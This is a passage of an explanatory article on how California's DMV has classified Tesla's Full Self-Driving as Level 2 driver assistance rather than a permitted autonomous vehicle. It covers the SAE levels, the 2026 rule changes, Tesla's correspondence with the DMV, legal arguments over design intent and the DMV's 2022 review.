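# California DMV's treatment of Tesla Full Self-Driving as Level 2 driver assistance

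## Where California draws the line between driver assistance and autonomous vehicles

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is software that Tesla sells for its vehicles. It steers, brakes and accelerates on highways and ordinary streets while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. California requires any company that runs autonomous vehicles (AVs) on its public roads to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV has treated FSD as driver assistance, which needs no such permit. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the agency ruled that Tesla's advertising used the phrase "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly to describe driver-assistance features. Tesla's later name for the product is FSD (Supervised).

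The California DMV therefore does not consider Full Self-Driving (FSD) to be self-driving, despite its name. Much of the argument over FSD conflates what the software can do today, what Tesla intends it to become, and what California law counts as autonomous. These can differ, and whether Tesla needs a permit depends only on the legal definition, which uses categories from an engineering scale.

### The SAE levels

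SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in a document called J3016. SAE calls the whole job of driving in traffic the dynamic driving task (DDT). It includes steering, speed control, signaling, planning maneuvers, and object and event detection and response (OEDR), which means noticing, recognizing and reacting to what is on the road. It does not include choosing where to go. The levels differ mainly in who performs the OEDR and who must step in when something goes wrong.

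In an unprotected left turn, the car has a green light but no arrow and must turn across oncoming traffic into a side street where someone may be crossing.

At Level 2, the car can creep forward, pick a gap in traffic and turn the wheel by itself. The driver must still watch the oncoming lane and the crosswalk, and must brake or steer as soon as the software makes a mistake, even without a warning. The software probably detects oncoming cars, since it would struggle to pick a gap otherwise, but the driver must not rely on it to do so.

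At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task while engaged, including object and event detection and response (OEDR), and the person may look away from the road. If a camera fails, the system alerts the person to take over, and the person must respond. Engineers call that response the fallback. At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback by bringing the car to a stable stop, so no one inside has to do anything. It works only within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

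The three turns might look the same to a bystander. The level describes how the driver and the software divide responsibility, not how well the car drives. Software that completes 99 out of 100 turns without help is still Level 2 if the driver has to watch all 100.

### "Capability" in the statute and the regulations

California's legislature first regulated autonomous vehicles in 2012. Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code defines "autonomous technology" as technology with the "capability to drive a vehicle" without a human operator's "active physical control or monitoring". The reference to monitoring matters most here, because a driver who watches the road with their hands in their lap is still monitoring.

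The California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019) also contains an exclusion. A car does not count as autonomous just because it has collision-avoidance systems such as automated emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keep assist or traffic jam assist. The exclusion also covers similar driver aids if they cannot drive the car without a human's control or monitoring. It therefore depends on what the system is capable of, as the main definition does.

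That 2019 definition did not include SAE levels. They entered California law through the DMV's regulations, in Title 13 of the state's code of regulations from section 227.02 onward. The California Legislature added them to the statute with a 2021 bill, SB 500, which defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. In practice, a developer of a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle needs a permit before driving it on public roads, according to the San Francisco transport agency SFMTA's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023).

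"Capability" is easy to judge in a finished product. Adaptive cruise control cannot drive a car alone, while a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat can. It is harder to judge in an unfinished system that a human supervises. Suppose a car's software completes most left turns but occasionally pulls out in front of an oncoming truck. The car is mechanically capable of driving itself, since it would keep going if the driver looked away, but it cannot do so safely. Its developer may also be building it to reach Level 4.

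Under the DMV's older rules, a need for human supervision did not settle whether a vehicle required a testing permit, since it applied both to prototypes that required one and to driver aids that did not. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defined an "autonomous test vehicle" as one whose technology does the driving while a test driver or someone at a remote station has to "continuously supervise" it. The definition required the vehicle to be "capable" of Levels 3 to 5 and excluded driver-assistance systems that could not sustain the driving task "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person". The DMV added that having a company employee in the car to monitor its performance did not affect its status.

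If "capable" in California's definition meant "already safe without supervision," the permit for testing with a driver would cover almost nothing, because companies use test drivers when they do not yet trust the software alone. J3016 avoids this problem by classifying a feature by the level its developer intends it to reach, so a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is still Level 4. But intent is hard to verify, because the developer holds most of the evidence. It can also be too broad a test, since a company selling a simple lane-keeping feature might hope to reach full autonomy one day. Critics who argue that FSD already meets California's definition rely heavily on intent, while the case for Level 2 rests on the driver's continuing duty to supervise.

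### What the DMV changed in April 2026

The DMV has since rewritten these definitions. It took comments on a first draft from April 25 to June 9, 2025, and on two rounds of changes in December 2025 and early 2026. The final rules were approved on April 28, 2026, the same date as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others later. Most public attention went to heavy trucks, which the rules allow for the first time. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules days before the first truck-testing permits were issued that August.

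The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* keeps the same permit threshold. An automated driving system is one that meets the description of Level 3, 4 or 5, and a true Level 2 system needs no permit. The rules now cite the April 2021 edition of J3016 instead of the September 2016 edition.

The test for deciding which side of the threshold a vehicle falls on did change, in ways that bear on a product like FSD:

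- An autonomous vehicle is now one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Levels 3 to 5. The older definition had only "capable".
- The DMV removed the driver-assistance exclusion from its regulation, as it explained in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The exclusion in the statute is a separate text, which the agency has no power to repeal.
- In classifying a vehicle, the DMV may use any relevant information. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives as examples a manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media sources.

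The first change appears to make the definition depend on design intent, but the drafting is unclear. Another sentence in the same definition requires that the vehicle "is capable of operating" without human control or monitoring, and doesn't mention goals. The DMV's 2025 explanation had applied the "goal" wording to that requirement too. A manufacturer could argue from the adopted text that present capability is still necessary, and the DMV could respond that this reading makes the word "goal" redundant in the sentence about SAE levels.

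The rules also introduce the "automated driving system service", in which a manufacturer supplies a car owner with software that makes the car operate as an autonomous vehicle when active. Tesla sells its software much like this, but the term covers only systems that legally count as autonomous. Together, the changes still require no permit for Level 2 systems, but they give the DMV firmer grounds for disputing a manufacturer's claim that its system is Level 2.

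The edition of J3016 may soon be out of date. In comments on the draft, SFMTA (2025) warned that some of the SAE terms the DMV relied on were very likely to change, possibly soon.

### Three permits and the duties they bring

A company whose vehicle meets the definition of an autonomous vehicle progresses through three DMV permits: testing with a driver, driverless testing, and deployment, which means release for public or commercial use.

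To get the first permit, the company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and it must test its vehicles under controlled conditions before taking them onto public roads. Since the 2026 amendment, it must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The permit costs $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and twenty test drivers, and lasts two years.

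Test drivers must be the company's employees, contractors or designees. The company must identify each driver to the DMV, and each must have held a valid license for three years, with a nearly clean driving record and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. Their training includes time behind the wheel with an experienced instructor and practice in recovering from hazards. During a test, the driver sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system and is ready to take over immediately. The company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

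If FSD counted as an autonomous vehicle, Tesla could send the software to customers only if it trained and registered each of them as a test driver under a testing permit, or obtained a deployment permit.

Before testing without a driver, a company must complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads under the first permit (500,000 for heavy trucks), in the conditions where it wants to operate. It must also certify that its system is Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link to each car, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The DMV's announcement of the rules sets the same mileage minimum for each testing phase before a company applies for deployment. The California DMV's *Article 3.8 Express Terms* (2025), the draft of the deployment rules, prohibits a company from deploying an autonomous vehicle on any public road until the DMV approves its application.

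Permit holders must also send the DMV the crash reports that federal regulators require, and their cars must store at least thirty seconds of sensor data from before any collision. For more than a decade, they also filed annual disengagement reports, which listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode and each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern.

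The 2026 rules replace disengagement reports with monthly reports of mileage, hard braking and system failures, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. The DMV reasoned that disengagement counts mixed cautious, routine takeovers with real faults and gave it little information about safety. San Francisco's agency did not necessarily oppose the switch, but it called the new system failure category "entirely subjective". This concern is fair because the manufacturer initially decides whether its own system failed.

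The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services, including those that use autonomous vehicles. Its requirements apply in addition to the DMV's, and the 2026 rules leave them unchanged, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

### Tesla's own testing permit

Tesla has long held the first of the DMV's permits. Slides from UGPTI (2019), a transportation research institute, list Tesla Motors as the holder of permit number AVT005. While holding it, Tesla developed and sold FSD outside the permit system.

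Tesla has barely used the permit. It logged no autonomous test miles in 2025, the sixth year in a row, according to state records cited in Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). A longer version of the same story, Aaj News' *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026), puts Tesla's total since 2016 at 562 miles, about 1 percent of what it would need to apply for driverless testing. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023. A DMV spokesperson said Tesla had not applied for any further permit as of February 2026.

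In written comments on the draft rules, Tesla questioned the need for testing on California roads and for minimum mileages. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has consulted for the DMV, told Reuters that Tesla implies it is waiting for regulators when "regulators are ready, and they are not".

The latest annual reports cover December 2024 through November 2025, when permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles. The reports exclude testing of systems below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). As long as FSD counted as Level 2, Tesla could have driven it any distance in California, with its own staff at the wheel, and still have reported zero miles. The mileage record therefore shows how Tesla classified its driving but not whether that classification was right.

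## What Tesla told the DMV in 2020 and 2021

In October 2020, Tesla released FSD Beta, a test version of FSD for ordinary streets, to a small group of employees and customers. Tesla called the feature "City Streets" in its dealings with the DMV. Tesla's older Autopilot software mainly kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Tesla described City Streets as able to drive a car to a chosen destination, respond to stop signs and traffic lights, and turn at intersections, as the federal road safety regulator NHTSA (2021) noted in a later letter to the company.

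The DMV had been pressing Tesla for details of its technology since late 2019 and had reminded the company that it had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). After the October release, the agency emailed again to ask for immediate clarification of what the software did, in case Tesla was using California roads without the right permit, according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*. The main correspondents were Miguel Acosta, chief of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, and Eric Williams, an associate general counsel at Tesla.

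### The letter of November 20, 2020

Williams answered that City Streets was a Level 2 feature and did not make a car autonomous under the DMV's definition. The argument rested on OEDR, the part of driving that consists of noticing things and reacting to them. In a passage reprinted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never*, Williams listed circumstances that the software could not recognize or respond to:

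- static objects and debris on the road
- emergency vehicles
- construction zones
- large intersections without signals or signs, where several roads meet
- anything hidden from the car's view
- bad weather
- vehicles in the car's path that behave in complicated or hostile ways
- unmapped roads

Because of these gaps, Williams wrote, the driver remained responsible for OEDR, so the software was not performing the whole dynamic driving task. The driver also had to watch the software and correct its mistakes. City Streets would not always warn the driver when it needed help, so the driver could not look away and wait for an alert, as a person may at Level 3. The car checked that the driver was engaged, partly by measuring turning force on the steering wheel, and switched the feature off if the driver was not.

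This accurately describes a Level 2 system, but an unfinished Level 4 prototype can have the same gaps. The classification therefore depended largely on what Tesla was trying to build, which the DMV asked about next.

### The two December letters

Acosta asked Tesla to describe the "intended functionality" of City Streets in its final public release and to provide any relevant documents. EV Pulse's *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" City Streets function will continue to be a SAE* quotes Acosta asking specifically which OEDR limitations from the November 20 letter would remain.

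Williams replied that Tesla expected the feature to stay "largely unchanged". The company was refining it with data from the pilot, but did not expect "significant enhancements in OEDR" or any other change that would shift responsibility for the entire driving task to the system. City Streets could not fully perform OEDR, so without enough improvement the driver would still have to do part of it, and the final release would still be Level 2.

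Williams then promised in the letter that Tesla would take "true autonomous features (SAE Levels 3+)" through its usual stages of development, validation and early release. Tesla would not release them to the general public until it had fully validated them and received any permits it needed.

Tesla sent the DMV two letters in December, though news reports often mention only one. The December 14 letter contains both the Level 2 forecast and the promise about permits. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* places them in the same letter, and the DMV later dated the promise to December 14. The December 28 letter contains the widely quoted statement that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system". Gruber (2021) took that date and quotation from *Car and Driver*.

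In the December 14 letter, Williams made a forecast about one feature, City Streets. In the December 28 letter, Williams described everything in the FSD package, but only as it stood at the time, since the sentence begins with "Currently". Tesla did not tell the DMV in either statement that the whole FSD package would always be Level 2.

The pilot had about 200 participants that December, 54 of them from outside Tesla. The company had recently added 88 people and told the DMV that it had phoned each non-employee among them to explain how the car would behave and what the driver had to do, according to The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"*. Tesla also applied its Level 2 classification in its disengagement report for 2020, stating that it had not tested any vehicle in autonomous mode on California's public roads.

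### The call of March 9, 2021

The letters became public in the second week of March 2021, when PlainSite, a legal transparency website, published about a year of correspondence between Tesla and the DMV. The Los Angeles Times covered it early on March 9, and *FSD Update*, a post by DarinCT, copied the article to a forum for Tesla Cybertruck owners. At 1:30 that afternoon, four DMV officials held a half-hour call with four Tesla employees, including Williams and CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software.

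The account of the call comes from a memo that Acosta wrote for the agency's files and that the California DMV (2021) released in May. The memo is one official's notes, not a transcript, and it mostly paraphrases what Tesla's employees said.

According to Acosta's notes, the pilot now had 824 vehicles in 37 states, most of them in California. Employees accounted for 753 and non-employees for 71. Together they had driven just over 153,000 miles with City Streets. Tesla planned to expand the pilot to about 1,600 participants by the end of that week. It would accept referrals from existing participants and vet the newcomers using insurance data from their cars. It would also replace the individual phone calls with a video, which it agreed to show to the DMV.

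The officials also asked about Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who was making announcements about the same pilot on Twitter:

- On March 5, Musk wrote that the beta program would double in size, and that the next version would go to ten times as many people.
- On March 6, Musk promised a "Download Beta" button in customers' cars in about ten days, citing high demand.
- On March 9, the day of the call, Musk wrote that the next build should finish testing by the end of the following week, and that the button should appear at about that time.

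Tesla employees told the DMV that they could not comment on the specifics of the button and that any expansion beyond 1,600 would need Musk's agreement.

Musk's claims about full autonomy were a bigger problem. In a December 2020 interview, he said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5, the highest SAE level, by the end of 2021, according to Ars Technica. Claims Journal (2021) reported that on a January 2021 earnings call he was "highly confident the car will be able to drive itself" more reliably than a human that year. Tesla's lawyer had told the DMV in November 2020 that the software could not recognize or respond to construction zones.

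The DMV asked Moore to address the Level 5 claim "from an engineering perspective". Acosta recorded the answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Acosta also wrote that Tesla was at Level 2 and that Musk was extrapolating from the software's rate of improvement. Tesla could not say whether that rate would get it to Level 5 by the end of the year.

It isn't clear which tweet Acosta meant. Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* suggested the posts about the download button, but those posts don't mention Level 5. The Verge thought the DMV was really asking about the January earnings call. The DMV's question best fits the account in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), which reported that Musk had both tweeted and spoken in January about reaching full autonomy that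 year.

### What 153,000 miles could show

Moore also told the DMV that Tesla would need to see something like 1 million or 2 million miles per driver interaction to move to higher levels of automation. Acosta's notes do not define "interaction", but it presumably means an occasion when the driver has to step in.

The whole pilot had covered 153,000 miles. Even if no driver had intervened, this would have been far too little driving to show that the software had reached Moore's threshold of 1 million to 2 million miles.

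Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If interventions happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without an intervention, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

| Miles driven without any intervention | Rate supported with 95 percent confidence |
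|---|---|
| 153,000 (the pilot's total by March 2021) | at most one per 51,000 miles |
| 3 million | at most one per 1 million miles |
| 6 million | at most one per 2 million miles |

A perfect pilot would therefore have supported a rate about twenty times worse than the lower end of Moore's range. The real requirement is stricter than the table shows because the calculation assumes the software stays the same. Tesla kept releasing new builds, and miles driven on an old build are weaker evidence about a new one.

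Tesla could have collected 3 million miles fairly quickly. The 824 vehicles had averaged about 186 miles each, so roughly 16,000 vehicles could have covered the distance at that rate, and Musk was already talking about a pilot of about that size. But the miles also had to be free of interventions. Tesla told the DMV that it tracked failures and deactivations, which Moore called "disengagements", and used video of them to improve the software. Acosta's notes include no count, but with the gaps described in the November letter, drivers would have had to intervene far more often than once in a million miles.

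Moore's threshold is a level of reliability, and neither California's definition nor the SAE levels include such a figure. Tesla's engineers wanted to reach it before letting drivers stop supervising, but Tesla could have needed a permit earlier, since the permit rules also cover prototypes that are far less reliable.

### The DMV's letter of April 21, 2021

In a follow-up letter six weeks later, Acosta noted that, "notwithstanding other public messaging from Tesla" about full automation, the company had repeated that City Streets was currently a Level 2 feature. Acosta encouraged Tesla to tell customers and the public clearly what the feature could do and why drivers had to monitor it. Acosta also warned that misunderstanding and misuse of the technology could have "tragic consequences".

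Four days earlier, a Tesla had hit a tree in Texas in a fatal crash. Police said at the time that no one had been in the driver's seat. The letter does not mention the crash, but the Los Angeles Times noted the timing.

Acosta also restated Tesla's promise about permits in broader terms. Williams had written in December that Tesla would get any required permits before releasing Level 3 features to the general public. Acosta, who also cited California's regulations, wrote that Tesla would seek permits before operating any autonomous vehicles on public roads. The difference matters because Tesla's development process included an "early release" stage, in which selected customers tried unfinished software. Williams' wording would have allowed Tesla to do this with a Level 3 feature before it had a permit. Acosta's wording ruled that out, as did the regulations, which require a permit for testing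 as well as for deployment.

In the letter, Acosta reported Tesla's classification but added no DMV finding and did not ask Tesla to apply for anything. Williams replied the next day and offered to call with an update on Tesla's progress, adding, "it's minor, nothing big". The DMV did not reopen the question of classification until January 2022.

### What the DMV released and withheld

PlainSite's second release, on May 6, 2021, contained the April letter and the notes of the March call. Aaron Greenspan, who runs the site, had asked the DMV on April 12 for records of any March call between Williams and Acosta. Electrek's *Tesla is more cautious about Full Self-Driving timeline with regulators* described PlainSite's founder as a known critic of Tesla who was suing Musk. That may explain the interest in these records, but the documents came from the DMV.

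PlainSite obtained the memo under the California Public Records Act, as NBC Bay Area reported. Reuters, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Confesses to California DMV Self-Driving Tech is Overhyped* (2021), mistakenly said PlainSite had used the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies.

In its cover letter, the DMV said it had withheld emails in which its lawyers, program staff and senior officials discussed the matter, preliminary drafts, and part of Acosta's memo. It argued that disclosure would discourage candid discussion inside the agency. It said the drafts concerned "potential regulatory and administrative actions" that staff were considering. This could mean action against Tesla, but the phrase is broad enough to cover a draft of the April letter. The DMV had given similar reasons in 2020, when it withheld records sought in a separate request by a journalist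 (Marshall 2020, *California DMV + Tesla Full Self-Driving*). Acosta was responsible for the decision to withhold both times.

The DMV had also tried to redact the memo's most famous line, the sentence about "engineering reality". Jalopnik reported that the DMV had blacked out the sentence, but the words were still in the file's text. The DMV said it redacted part of the memo to protect its own deliberations, so it may have regarded the sentence as Acosta's conclusion from the call, though the words "per CJ" suggest that the view was Moore's. The DMV left the rest of the paragraph visible, including the statements that Musk was extrapolating and that Tesla could not say whether it would reach Level 5 that year.

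### Whether Tesla told two different stories

Axios concluded that Tesla was telling customers and investors one thing and legal authorities another. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the Los Angeles Times in March that Tesla's marketing obviously contradicted what its engineers and lawyers were telling the DMV. Customers had money at stake because the FSD option cost $10,000 at the time and Musk had told buyers that autonomy would make their cars more valuable. Some critics read the December 14 letter as an admission that FSD would never drive itself.

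Electrek disagreed with that last reading, arguing that the letter covered only City Streets and that Tesla could later add a feature that took over responsibility for driving. After the May release, Electrek also said that engineers naturally speak more carefully to regulators than Musk does on Twitter, and that Musk probably believed the timelines, even though Tesla kept missing them.

The wording of the letters supports Electrek on the first point. Williams wrote about the final release of City Streets and mentioned Level 3 features separately, as still to come. Ars Technica also thought the harshest reading was not quite fair to Tesla, which planned to build more advanced software.

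Electrek's defense explains the timing less well. Musk was publicly predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021 while Tesla was telling the DMV that it could not say whether this would happen. Musk may well have been sincere, but customers heard his confident forecast and learned of Tesla's doubts only because PlainSite requested the records.

It was also unclear whether Tesla's later autonomous features would grow out of City Streets or be developed separately. In 2019, Musk had described three stages in which Tesla would finish all the features, make them good enough that the driver could stop paying attention, and then convince regulators. Electrek described City Streets as the last piece of the first stage, with full self-driving to follow as Tesla gathered data and refined the system. If so, City Streets was an early version of an autonomous system, and Tesla left the most important part out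 of its answer about "intended functionality". If Tesla instead meant to build its autonomous features separately, its answer to the DMV was complete, but customers who thought they were testing an early version of a self-driving car were mistaken. Ars Technica thought the letters suggested separate development, which would bring Tesla closer to the view of its rival Waymo that driver assistance does not gradually turn into autonomy.

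Smith thought the wording of California's definition gave the DMV grounds either to require Tesla to apply for a permit or to let it go without one.

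## The 2022 review and the advertising case

In December 2021, Smith argued that the DMV should make Tesla follow the same rules as other companies testing automated driving systems. The agency reopened the question the following month. It does not appear to have published an answer, but in a separate case it found that the language Tesla used to sell the software had broken state law.

### The argument that FSD needed a permit

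Smith's *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* bases its argument on the permit for testing with a driver. If a car that needs a person at the wheel didn't count as autonomous, that permit would apply to no cars, a "null set" in Smith's words. The rules must therefore cover unfinished systems. Such a system can arguably drive a car without a human watching, though not yet safely, much as some children can.

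On the road, an unfinished autonomous system looks like ordinary driver assistance, since both work until they make a mistake and the driver steps in. To separate them, Smith distinguished a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally driver assistance. But its name indicated a more ambitious goal, and the word "beta" indicated that it was still being developed toward that goal. Musk had also written that Tesla could not test every hardware configuration internally, "hence public beta".

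Smith then compared Tesla's customers with test drivers. Tesla selected the customers who got the beta and warned them that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". They had to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to act immediately. California's statute requires nearly the same of test drivers. These drivers may be the manufacturer's designees as well as its employees or contractors. Smith concluded that Tesla was testing an autonomous system on California roads without following the state's testing rules.

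J3016 supports part of this argument. In its later editions, J3016 warns that "it is incorrect to classify" an automated driving feature as driver assistance simply because a test driver has to supervise it on the road. Smith acknowledged that the edition California cited in 2021 did not contain the warning. The edition the state has cited since April 2026 does, so this part of the argument is stronger now than when Smith made it.

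William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). J3016 requires a Level 4 system to do all the driving with no expectation that the user will intervene. Tesla described its system on its website as "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" without any action from the person in the driver's seat. They argued that FSD Beta was therefore Level 4 regardless of how well it drove, because J3016 classifies a feature by its design intent. If Tesla expected the driver to handle the fallback, FSD Beta would be Level 3, which also needs a permit.

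Widen and Koopman disagreed with Smith about which permit Tesla lacked. California's regulations described a designee as someone who operates the manufacturer's vehicles, and Tesla's customers drove their own. On their reading, the customers could not be test drivers, so Tesla was deploying autonomous vehicles without a deployment permit. Tesla would then have needed the DMV to approve FSD for public use, whereas under Smith's reading it could have complied by training and registering its beta customers. The DMV's 2026 rules may favor Smith, because they define a designee as someone authorized to operate the manufacturer's vehicles "or automated driving system", which could describe a customer running Tesla's software in their own car.

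Widen and Koopman's case is weakest where it relies on marketing copy as evidence of what Tesla's engineers were building. Tesla had told the DMV in December 2020 that it expected the final release of City Streets to remain Level 2. Widen and Koopman replied that Tesla might never issue a "final release" and could keep the feature in beta indefinitely. Their suspicion was reasonable, but it did not show the feature's design intent.

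They also pointed out that if Tesla denied aiming for Level 4, it was misleading the customers who paid for "Full Self-Driving". The DMV later pursued Tesla on the ground that its marketing misled customers.

### The DMV's reply and the problem of other carmakers

The DMV held that FSD could not do all the driving. In January 2022, it explained that it had concluded FSD Beta was Level 2 after watching several demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley. At a demonstration in November 2020, the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own".

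This is good evidence about how FSD performed, and Smith did not dispute it. But the same is true of any prototype that still needs a test driver. To answer Smith, the DMV would have to show that under California law, only a system's present capabilities matter. The exclusion for driver assistance in its regulations at the time gave that reading some support, but if the exclusion covered every car that needed monitoring, Smith's "null set" problem would arise again.

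Smith's position has a difficulty too, because many carmakers sell Level 2 systems and may hope to automate more of the driving later. PropertyCasualty360's *The latest on autonomous vehicles* (2025) lists Ford's BlueCruise, GM's Super Cruise, Volvo's Pilot Assist, and systems from Kia, Nissan, Hyundai and others. If a company's ambitions were enough to classify its current product as autonomous, California might have to require permits for much of the car market.

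Smith had addressed a version of this problem in 2016, when he compared Uber's test cars with Tesla's Autopilot. Both had a supervising driver, and both companies collected data to reach a higher level of automation. But Uber called its cars self-driving and put them on the road to develop its technology, while Tesla did not call Autopilot self-driving and its owners mostly used it for ordinary trips. The same reasoning would probably leave BlueCruise and Super Cruise outside the permit rules. By 2021 Tesla was also using the term "self-driving", and Smith thought it had given FSD Beta to a select few customers to test it.

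These criteria are useful, but Tesla could stop meeting them without changing how its software drives. It could rename the product or release the beta so widely that its users no longer look like a test group. Widen and Koopman put the number of beta testers at about 2,000 in September 2021. A year later, about 160,000 drivers in North America had access.

Design intent is a firmer test when applied to a particular feature, as in J3016. Ford might want to sell a fully self-driving car one day, but BlueCruise would still be Level 2 if Ford designed it to need a driver. For FSD, the DMV would have to establish whether Tesla meant City Streets itself to become autonomous or planned a separate feature for that. Tesla's 2020 letters had left this unclear.

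### The review of 2022

On December 7, 2021, Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state Senate's transportation committee, wrote to DMV director Steve Gordon. The letter, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (2021), described videos in which FSD appeared to make serious errors and only the driver's quick reaction prevented a collision. Gonzalez did not know whether the videos were authentic or how safe FSD was overall. She asked how the DMV assessed the beta trials, whether they endangered the public, and what the agency would do if it found them unsafe.

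The letter did not ask whether Tesla needed a permit, but Gordon's five-page reply in January 2022 took up that question. Gordon wrote that the DMV had previously concluded that FSD Beta fell outside its autonomous vehicle regulations. It had recently told Tesla that it was "revisiting" that decision, for four reasons quoted by Hawkins in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*:

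- recent software updates
- videos showing dangerous use of the technology
- open investigations by NHTSA
- the opinions of other experts

Of these, the software updates bore most directly on what FSD could do. The videos and investigations were mainly evidence of danger, which a Level 2 system can also pose. NHTSA was also investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles that involved Autopilot, a different product. The experts' opinions probably included arguments like Smith's, but Gordon promised to require permits only if "the capabilities of the feature" met the legal definition, regardless of what Tesla was aiming for.

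Reclassification would have made much more information public. Tesla would have had to report every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, as Claims Journal noted in *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). It would also have had to file disengagement reports.

By May 2022 the DMV had announced nothing. It told Gonzalez that it had no timeline or projected completion date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets*. Gonzalez considered holding a hearing.

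DMV officials had cited advice from PATH, a transportation research program at Berkeley, to support the earlier decision. In the same article, Steven Shladover, a research engineer at PATH, said the program had given only technical advice about what automated systems could do. "We're not legal experts," he said. He also thought Tesla had made it clear that its design intent for FSD was autonomous driving. PATH's advice therefore supported the DMV's view of how FSD performed, but not its legal conclusion that this performance was what mattered.

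Tesla demonstrated FSD Beta again on October 26, 2022, at the DMV's headquarters in Sacramento. The head of the Highway Patrol and a deputy secretary of the state transportation agency attended, along with three of the DMV's outside advisers. TimesLIVE's *Tesla gives demo to agency probing self driving claims* (2022) identifies the advisers as Smith, Shladover and Michael Wagner, the chief executive of Edge Case Research, an autonomous vehicle safety company.

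Tesla had tried to keep some of the consultants out. Jennifer Cohen, its head of policy in California, wrote to Miguel Acosta at the DMV to question the presence of consultants who had made "negative public statements about Tesla", according to emails that Bloomberg obtained and Electrek quoted. She added that Tesla had received no assurance that "their bias" was not influencing the agency, InsideEVs reported in *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*. Acosta replied that the consultants helped the DMV examine technology in use on California's roads.

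Tesla had some reason to object. Smith had already argued publicly that the company was breaking the testing rules, which was close to the question under review. But Smith was an adviser, and the DMV made the decision. Excluding everyone who had expressed a view would also have removed Shladover, whose research group the DMV had relied on when it classified FSD as Level 2.

After the demonstration, Bloomberg (2022) described the review as covering the "intended design and technological capabilities" of Tesla's vehicles. That scope was broader than the one in Gordon's January letter, which suggests that the DMV was by then considering design intent. The agency would not discuss the details because the review was still open.

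The DMV does not appear to have published an outcome of the 2022 review. Its later statements still treat FSD as driver assistance. In December 2025, it announced that Teslas with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them "and cannot now", and it repeated this in February 2026. Both announcements were about advertising, and neither mentions the review.

The rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 address some of the review's problems. They let the agency classify a vehicle using evidence much like what it had about Tesla in 2022. They also extend the rule that a monitor's presence does not affect a car's status. The older wording, shown alongside the proposed changes in the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), covered only the manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees. The new wording covers anyone who monitors the car and handles the fallback,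 so it could include a customer. The change would matter only if the DMV first decided that the car was autonomous.

### The advertising case

While the permit question was open, the DMV was also investigating Tesla's advertising. State regulations bar carmakers from implying in their marketing that a car can drive autonomously when it cannot. The DMV opened the investigation in May 2021, seven months before Gonzalez's letter.

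Reports give two dates for the formal accusations. The DMV filed an administrative complaint in July 2022 and spent the next year researching the case before it asked for a hearing date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It filed again on November 20, 2023, accusing Tesla of numerous false statements about Autopilot and FSD. The DMV's summary of the case mentions only accusations filed in November 2023. The later filing was probably an update of the 2022 complaint.

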